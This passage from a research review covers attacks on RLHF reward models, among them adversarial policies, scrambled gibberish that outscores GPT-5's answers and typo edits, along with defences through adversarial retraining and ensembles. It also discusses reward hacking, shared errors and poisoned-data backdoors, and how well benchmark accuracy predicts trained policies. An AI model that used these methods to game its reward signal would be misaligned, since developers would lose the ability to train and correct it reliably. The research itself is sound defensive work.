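Disagreement between two reward models does not prove that a response is bad, so a separate judge has to confirm each success. An attack succeeds if the target ranks the attacking response above another response and the judge ranks it below. Bukharin and colleagues first tested this in a laboratory setup like that of Gao and colleagues, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For this test, they also used a stricter criterion, which required the attacking response's true reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean for ordinary responses.

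Adv-RM met the strict criterion on all 128 test prompts. A policy deliberately overoptimized against the target, with three times the best number of training steps, met the criterion on 1.3%. Neither replacing words with synonyms nor rewriting responses in styles such as Shakespearean English ever met it. On the training prompts, Adv-RM's strict success rate was 93%. It fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights and 0% without the requirement of an above-average target score.

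### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the best performers on RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge confirmed an error.

| Target | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overoptimized policy, people | Synonyms, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
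| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each example, judged 50 examples per method, so the human figures have standard errors of about five or six points. The language models had to prefer the same response in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as failures, which lowers their rates. They may also make the same mistakes as the target. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, so the evidence comes mainly from the annotators and DeepSeek-R1.

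The errors differed from model to model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) attacked it without using a second reward model. The attacking policy writes a response, and a fixed table replaces each token with a different one, which turns the text into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and GRPO trains the policy to raise that score.

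| Responses | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.8 | 100% |

The reward model scores random tokens far below real answers, so a tester who tried a few random strings would wrongly conclude that it handles nonsense well. In another version of the attack, the score also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30.

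Much simpler edits also work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) took rejected responses from RewardBench 2 that the reward models had correctly scored below the preferred one, and searched for up to 512 steps for typos and word swaps that raised their scores. The same Skywork model scored 84% of the edited responses above the preferred one. The figure was 57% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 86% for the 1-billion-parameter version, so larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Nobody checked that the edited responses were still worse, but hundreds of typos are unlikely to have improved them.

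### Adding the responses to the training data

Bukharin and colleagues also used Adv-RM to improve reward models, though not the three large ones they had attacked earlier. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on a public preference dataset, attacked them, and added about 1,000 new pairs to the data. Each pair contains an ordinary response that the attacked model scores above average and a response generated by the attack, with the ordinary one automatically labeled as better. They then retrained the reward models from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks.

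The RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. The score for ordinary chat fell by about one point, and the score for difficult chat rose by about three.

RLHF changed much more. With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. In the laboratory setup, the best true reward during training was only slightly higher, but the final true reward was clearly higher because it declined less after its peak. The retrained model therefore mainly helps developers who cannot measure the true reward and stop training at its peak.

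The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacking responses are so similar that the reward model overfits to them.

### A worse test loss and a better policy

Tamber and colleagues used examples that were easier to produce. They studied reward models alongside two kinds of search-engine model, since all of them assign scores to texts. During training they made small changes to each text, such as a typo, a swapped token or an unrelated inserted sentence, and penalized the model if the change raised the score. They also slightly changed the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Training against one kind of change often gave little protection against others, so they combined four methods.

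They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies with the resulting reward models and had a language model compare the policies' answers on 1,774 prompts. The last two columns show how often each policy won and lost against the one trained with the base reward model, at two strengths of the KL penalty.

| Adversarial training | Held-out loss | RewardBench 2 | Wins and losses, λ = 0.01 | Wins and losses, λ = 0.02 |
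|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 0.157 | 70.3 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.154 | 71.4 | 46.3% – 42.6% | 46.1% – 39.9% |
| Strong | 0.158 | 70.3 | 46.5% – 42.5% | 45.8% – 38.9% |

The reward model with the strongest adversarial training had the worst held-out loss and the same RewardBench 2 accuracy as the base model. Its policies were still significantly better than the base model's, and about as good as those from medium training. They also stayed closer to the reference policy.

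The losses differ by only 0.001, which could easily be chance variation in training. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, strong training gave a slightly lower loss than the base, 0.182 against 0.184. The experiment is therefore good evidence that held-out loss can miss an improvement in a reward model, but it gives no reason to think that a higher loss is itself useful.

### Searching where an ensemble disagrees

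*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) extends the idea of a second model to an ensemble of five. Each model estimates the probability that one of two responses is better than the other. All five share a base model, but each was trained on about 10,000 comparisons from its own set of prompts. The variance of their probabilities measures how much they disagree.

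On new comparisons, the ensemble's average verdict was wrong 24.3% of the time, as judged by a language model that stood in for the true preference. Among the tenth of comparisons where its members disagreed most, it was wrong 40.6% of the time. Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement predicts a wrong verdict on a pair, while Bukharin and colleagues tested whether it predicts a bad response. Their results therefore need not conflict, even though Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and true reward for ordinary responses (−0.05). For responses from Adv-RM, they found a strong correlation (−0.70).

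The search is a game between two policies. The Leader writes a response and tries to keep disagreement low. The Follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes disagreement as high as possible. As a measure of disagreement, the closeness of the average probability to 50% predicted errors better than variance did, but the Follower could maximize it by copying the Leader's response. Every member gives exactly 50% for a copy, so the variance is zero.

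Formenti and colleagues flagged a comparison if its variance would put it in the top tenth of comparisons from untrained policies. After training, 9.6% of all comparisons were both flagged and wrong, up from 4.4%, but the total share of wrong verdicts fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. Only 29.7% of the trained policies' flagged comparisons were wrong, so labeling random comparisons from the untrained policies would have found more errors per human label, though some of those errors were probably near ties. The study did not retrain the ensemble on the errors, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve it.

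### Would ordinary training produce these responses?

An error in a reward model harms RLHF only if training leads the policy to it, and it is doubtful that ordinary training would lead to some of these responses. Unlike ordinary training, Adv-RM rewards its policy for a low score from a second model. Ordinary training also pushes toward the highest scores, while a response from Adv-RM only has to beat the average. When Bukharin and colleagues overoptimized policies against the three leading reward models, annotators confirmed errors in only 18% to 24% of cases. In the laboratory setup, such policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

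The objection is even stronger for the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their replacement table made the policy produce nonsense from the first step. Suppose a normal reference policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens a probability of one in a thousand, which is high for nonsense. A policy that always gave one such response would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats. Even with λ = 0.01, the penalty would be about 140, far more than the 26 points by which the gibberish outscores GPT-5's answers.

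But the errors that Adv-RM finds must overlap at least partly with those that ordinary training exploits, because correcting them let ordinary RLHF run longer. Part of the benefit may come from teaching the reward model to reject anything out of place. A simpler method that uses answers to other prompts as bad examples also did well in the same comparison, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

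Some errors in highly rated reward models require no search. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and a matching one that exploits a known weakness, and found severe failures on particular types of pair. Ordinary policies already write long, flattering and overconfident answers, so policy gradient can reinforce these traits from the start.

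### Errors that the search misses

A search that finds no errors does not show that a reward model is safe. Adv-RM learns only from responses that its policy samples, so it would probably miss a set like B if the nonsense string were rare enough. It also uses a fixed collection of prompts, so it would not find a backdoor whose cue is not in those prompts.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem of errors that both reward models share. If both models give a worthless response a score of 3, Adv-RM's objective with w = 10 is 3 − 30 = −27 for that response and about 0 for an average one, so the search avoids shared errors. Such errors are likely when both models were trained on the same data, and poisoned data could give both the same backdoor.

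Adding reward models to an ensemble helps only if their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the members had separate pretraining runs, but some errors remained because every member made them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: if the members share a bias, the ensemble converges to a policy that fits the biased average.

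Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every reward model shares. If every model wrongly adds a point for a confident tone, the scores are the same as they would be if a confident tone really made a response one point better. When errors are only partly shared, disagreement between the models reveals only the part that differs. If two reward models have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes 5% of the error variance, and only that 5% appears as disagreement.

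In one test with real models, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the test measured errors against another reward model, and noise in that model looks exactly like an error all four share.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for reward model errors without relying on disagreement. One policy looks for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while a detector learns to recognize the exploiting responses from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

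Measuring a shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as the correct answers to mathematics problems. Afrin and Shihab use such evidence to derive an upper bound on the quality lost when an ensemble picks the best of several responses. With 80 pairs of responses to school mathematics problems, the bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

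## How well test scores predict the trained policy

The earlier sections covered errors that someone had planted or searched for. More often, developers choose among reward models that nobody has tampered with, and they want to know whether the one with the best test score will also produce the best policy. To find out, researchers must train policies on many reward models and compare the policies' performance with the reward models' test scores.

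### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made many such comparisons while training few policies. Using preference pairs from a pool of about 112,000, they trained ten reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different percentage of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. This gave them 90 pairs of true reward and proxy from ten policies per optimization method.

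They measured accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses, and optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same prompts with best-of-n and PPO. They set the KL penalty to zero.

Nobody knows the best possible policy for a language model, so they could not calculate regret exactly. They used a ratio instead:

(true reward after optimizing the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimizing the true reward − true reward at the start)

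The ratio is the share of the possible gain in true reward that the policy still achieves when it trains on the proxy. If the true reward starts at 1, reaches 3 when the policy trains on the true reward, and reaches 2.5 when it trains on the proxy, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. The paper calls this a measure of regret, but higher values are better.

| Link between accuracy and share of gain kept | Best-of-n | PPO |
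|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Choosing a proxy by accuracy is clearly better than choosing at random. For the last row, picking one of the nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average, and always picking the second best would score 0.5. But a Pearson correlation of 0.64 means accuracy accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the PPO results. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce considerably different policies.

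In one comparison, proxies with roughly 70% to 80% accuracy caused hardly any overoptimization under best-of-n when the true reward was the model trained on unflipped labels. When the true reward was instead the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, nearly all proxies in that accuracy range made the true reward rise and then noticeably fall.

This would not happen if each proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Accuracy would then determine how much of a response's apparent lead is real. If the proxy ranks a share e of pairs wrongly, a response that scores c points above average is truly better than average by c × cos²(πe). That is 35% of the apparent lead at 70% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 65% at 80%, which is close to the nearly straight line that Wen and colleagues calculated numerically. The true reward would also keep rising with n, however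 noisy the proxy. A decline therefore means that the errors are not independent noise, and accuracy does not measure how they differ from it.

The ten reward models share a base model and most of their training labels, and differ mainly in how much noise those labels contain. Reward models from different developers also differ in their data and base models, so their accuracy probably predicts the trained policy less well than it did for these ten.

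### What to put in the test set

Wen and colleagues then varied the test to see what made accuracy a better predictor. Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted best-of-n results on mathematics better (rank correlation 0.61) than accuracy on ordinary chat prompts did (0.29). PPO did not follow this pattern. Accuracy on mathematics prompts hardly predicted PPO results on mathematics (0.15), and the best predictor of PPO results on chat was accuracy on safety prompts (0.61, against 0.35 for chat prompts). This may be because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one kind of prompt affects its answers to others.

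The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts. As the share grew, the correlation weakened steadily for PPO but was less affected for best-of-n.

It seems natural to test a reward model on responses from the policy that a developer plans to train. The evidence for this was weak:

| Source of the test responses | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
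|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench, many models | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses were the best choice for PPO and the worst for best-of-n, but most of the differences are about the size of the reported uncertainty, around 0.04. The quality of the responses had more effect than their source. The most useful pairs contained an average response and a worse one for best-of-n, and a good response and an average one for PPO.

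Adding responses to each prompt helped a little. With two responses per prompt, the rank correlation was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, it rose to 0.656 and 0.671 using accuracy over all ten pairs, and to 0.677 and 0.688 using the best of the other ranking measures. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. For a fixed number of human comparisons with noisy labels, this held for best-of-n but not for PPO.

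Calibration error, which compares the probabilities implied by a reward model's scores with how often it is right, was the only measure that predicted the trained policy badly. Its rank correlation was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The low correlation for best-of-n is unsurprising because best-of-n ignores the size of the scores. The PPO result is more concerning because PPO does use their size. Held-out log-loss also depends on the size of the scores, but the study did not include it.

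### 113 reward models and best-of-16

The most favourable evidence for accuracy as a predictor comes from *RewardBench 2*. Many benchmarks take their prompts from the same tests that developers later use to judge policies, so a high correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance may come partly from this overlap. *RewardBench 2* takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased questions by real users, and checks all its prompts against twenty common tests. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In the first five, only one of the four responses to each prompt is good, so random guessing scores 25%.

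Ties, the domain of prompts with several right answers, is the only one where the size of the scores matters. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise RLHF would train the policy to prefer one right answer to another, such as red to green.

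To test how well the benchmark predicts performance, the team had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. Of the benchmark's domains, factuality was the most predictive, and mathematics was especially predictive of results on the mathematics and coding tests.

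The 16 responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. The team also tried stronger models, but these answered correctly so often that the reward model's choice of response mattered less. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary enough in correctness for that choice to matter. It also covers reward models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

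### The same benchmark and PPO

The team also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. These are seven of the 17:

| Base of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
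| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column make sense.)

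Of the 17 reward models, the one in the top row had the highest benchmark score and the best result with best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, about as little as a reward model that scored below chance on the benchmark.

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Once a reward model of this kind was decent, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy.

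The correlation over the whole set depends almost entirely on the three reward models with flipped labels:

| Correlation with the RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 reward models | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on flipped labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |

Hardly any developer would consider a reward model trained on flipped labels, so the second row is closer to the choice they face. In that row, the reward models with higher scores produced worse PPO policies. This negative correlation comes mainly from the three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had the three highest scores and the three lowest PPO results of the 14.

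*RewardBench 2* attributes this to lineage, meaning that a reward model does best in RLHF if it starts from the same model as the policy or a close relative. The relative must be quite close, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as mismatched even though they share a base model and differ only in later training. A mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork data led to PPO scores of 57.0 and 58.5. The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

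Why lineage matters so much is still unclear. The paper shows that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, but this doesn't explain why a policy fails to improve. Reward variance is another possible explanation, since it depends on both the policy and the reward model. The paper also tested only three mismatched reward models, all from one family. Still, its finding is consistent with an earlier result from Razin and colleagues, who found that the best reward model for one starting policy could be the worst for another.

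The PPO column reports the best checkpoint from several settings, so it leaves out most of the damage from overoptimization. A developer who can't measure true quality could not pick that checkpoint.

Four other tests also ranked the mismatched reward models highly, so switching benchmarks would not have helped. Across the 17 reward models, scores on *RewardBench 2* and these four tests correlated with each other at between 0.89 and 0.98. The paper recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

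### A benchmark for individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* claims that its scores correlate significantly better than those of existing benchmarks with performance under both best-of-n and PPO. It tests whether a reward model can tell what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covers a list of things the user cares about and another that deliberately avoids them. Human raters gave the two kinds of response average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

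The claim is plausible, but the study's design partly explains the finding. The study evaluates the trained policies with the same kind of personal list that separates good responses from bad ones in the benchmark. A test that shares its criterion with the final evaluation should predict that evaluation better than a test of general quality. The finding is useful for a developer who wants personalized answers, but it doesn't show that the benchmark would predict factual accuracy or safety.

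It is also unclear what the accuracy measures. In the main tests, the reward models are not given the user's history, so they can succeed only where the user's wishes overlap with what most people want. The rejected responses were also a little worse in general, with raters scoring them between 4.30 and 4.55 for helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred ones. A reward model with no information about the user could use that difference to choose correctly.

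### Why it can help to score a mediocre response too low

All these benchmarks count every misranked pair as a fault, but Shang and colleagues prove that some misrankings make a policy improve faster than it would under the true reward.

Take five responses with perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, so that each logit again changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times the gap between its reward and the average:

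| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Logit change, true reward | Logit change if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the average reward starts at 0. The mediocre response is ten times as common as the best one and nearly as good, so its logit rises eight times as fast, and the probability of the best response falls at first. As the mediocre response becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.8. The mediocre response's reward is then barely above the average, and the best response's reward is only a little above it. Because the best response is also very rare, training almost stops.

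If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response −1, the starting average is −0.9 and only the best response is above it. Only the best response's logit rises, so the policy moves directly toward that response. This proxy is less accurate because it gives the mediocre response the same reward as the bad ones. With ties counted as half correct, its accuracy on the seven pairs with different true rewards is 79%, compared with 100% for the true reward.

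The theorem covers the case where the best response starts with a very small probability p. As p shrinks, the time to get close to the maximum reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most as fast as 1/p under the proxy. The difference between the two times can therefore be arbitrarily large. Their guaranteed ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best response 10¹³ times rarer multiplies it by ten, though the actual ratio may be larger.

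The benefit also depends on how similar the responses' features are, so wrongly scoring the mediocre response low can help one policy and harm another. If the features of the best and mediocre responses point in opposing directions, the true reward makes the delay worse, and the policy may never get past the mediocre response. But if the features are similar enough, raising the probability of the mediocre response also raises that of the best one, and scoring the mediocre response low can stop the policy from ever getting close to the best one.

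Shang and colleagues also saw the stalling in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and counted a response as correct only if it met both. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each constraint, and a strict reward gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, the partial-credit reward could lead it to learn that constraint and ignore the harder one, while the strict reward taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases the partial-credit reward taught both constraints and the strict reward failed, particularly when the untrained model almost never met both.

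### Accuracy that ignores harmless mistakes

Their theory suggests a different way to count. Since training generally pushes down any response that scores below the policy's average, it may not matter if the reward model puts two such responses in the wrong order. Harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a test example as correct if

highest score of a rejected response < the larger of (score of the preferred response, average score of the policy's own responses)

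Suppose the policy's responses have an average reward of 0.5, and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.1 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the rejected response scored 0.7, both measures would count a mistake. Calculating the average requires sampling from the policy, which takes much less computation than training it.

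Under this rule, a reward model that scores all the test responses below the policy's own would get 100%, even if it ordered the test responses at random. A reward model related to the policy could gain some undeserved credit this way without any deception, since *RewardBench 2* found that reward models favour text from their own base model.

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and 13 reward models with a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM served as the true reward. For each measure, they calculated its rank correlation with the gain in true reward, and how much of the largest gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scored best on that measure.

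Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than ordinary accuracy on both counts, unlike the weighting by probability mentioned earlier. The results were similar with a different dataset, with a different true reward, and when a GPT model judged the policies. But the correlations in the main experiment were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, so the repeated pattern of improvement is more convincing than any single result.

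A reward model's accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted the gain in true reward much better than its score on *RewardBench 2* did. The *RewardBench 2* scores correlated negatively with that gain, and a developer who chose the reward model with the best score would have lost a large share of the possible gain.

Shang and colleagues give two reasons why prediction stayed weak even on the right prompts. First, a ranking contains little information about the true reward because it does not show how much better the preferred response is. Second, test sets leave out many of the prompts and responses that matter in training. In their theory, a harmful error and a helpful one can also look the same in a ranking. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know which responses are mediocre and how the policy relates them to better ones.

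### Where the studies disagree

| Study | Reward models | Judge of the policy | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 with different label noise | Another of the ten | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | Scores on standard tests | 0.87 | 0.72, or −0.72 without flipped labels |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 with a wide range of benchmark scores | ArmoRM | – | Below 0.4 on training prompts, negative on RewardBench 2 |

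(The middle row gives Pearson correlations and the others rank correlations.)

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the reward model is used. In the two studies that tested both best-of-n and PPO, accuracy predicted best-of-n performance better than PPO performance. This is expected because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Reports that *RewardBench 2* correlates with performance at 0.87 and that it correlates negatively may therefore both be correct.

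For reinforcement learning, the results of *RewardBench 2* and Shang and colleagues agree more than they seem to. In both studies, once the reward models that nobody would use are excluded, higher benchmark scores went with worse policies. *RewardBench 2* attributes this mostly to mismatched lineage between the reward model and the policy. Shang and colleagues used the same 13 reward models with policies from three families, so most of their combinations were probably mismatched too.

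The prompts explain another part, and the evidence for this is more direct. Shang and colleagues kept the policies and reward models the same and changed only the test data, which made the correlations negative. Wen and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect when they rewrote the prompts. In Shang and colleagues' comparison, the responses changed along with the prompts, so the prompts may not explain the whole change.

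One disagreement is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues found that more accurate reward models gave better PPO policies, even though every reward model had the same base as the policy and the test used the training prompts. *RewardBench 2* found almost no difference among policies trained with nine reward models that were also well matched to the policy. Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty, which left the policies freer to exploit errors, and they measured the true reward directly. *RewardBench 2* used a KL penalty, kept the best checkpoint, and judged the policies by tests of knowledge and skill, where PPO changed scores by only about six points. Each of *RewardBench 2*'s choices would tend to hide differences between reward models, but neither study varied them separately to measure their effects.
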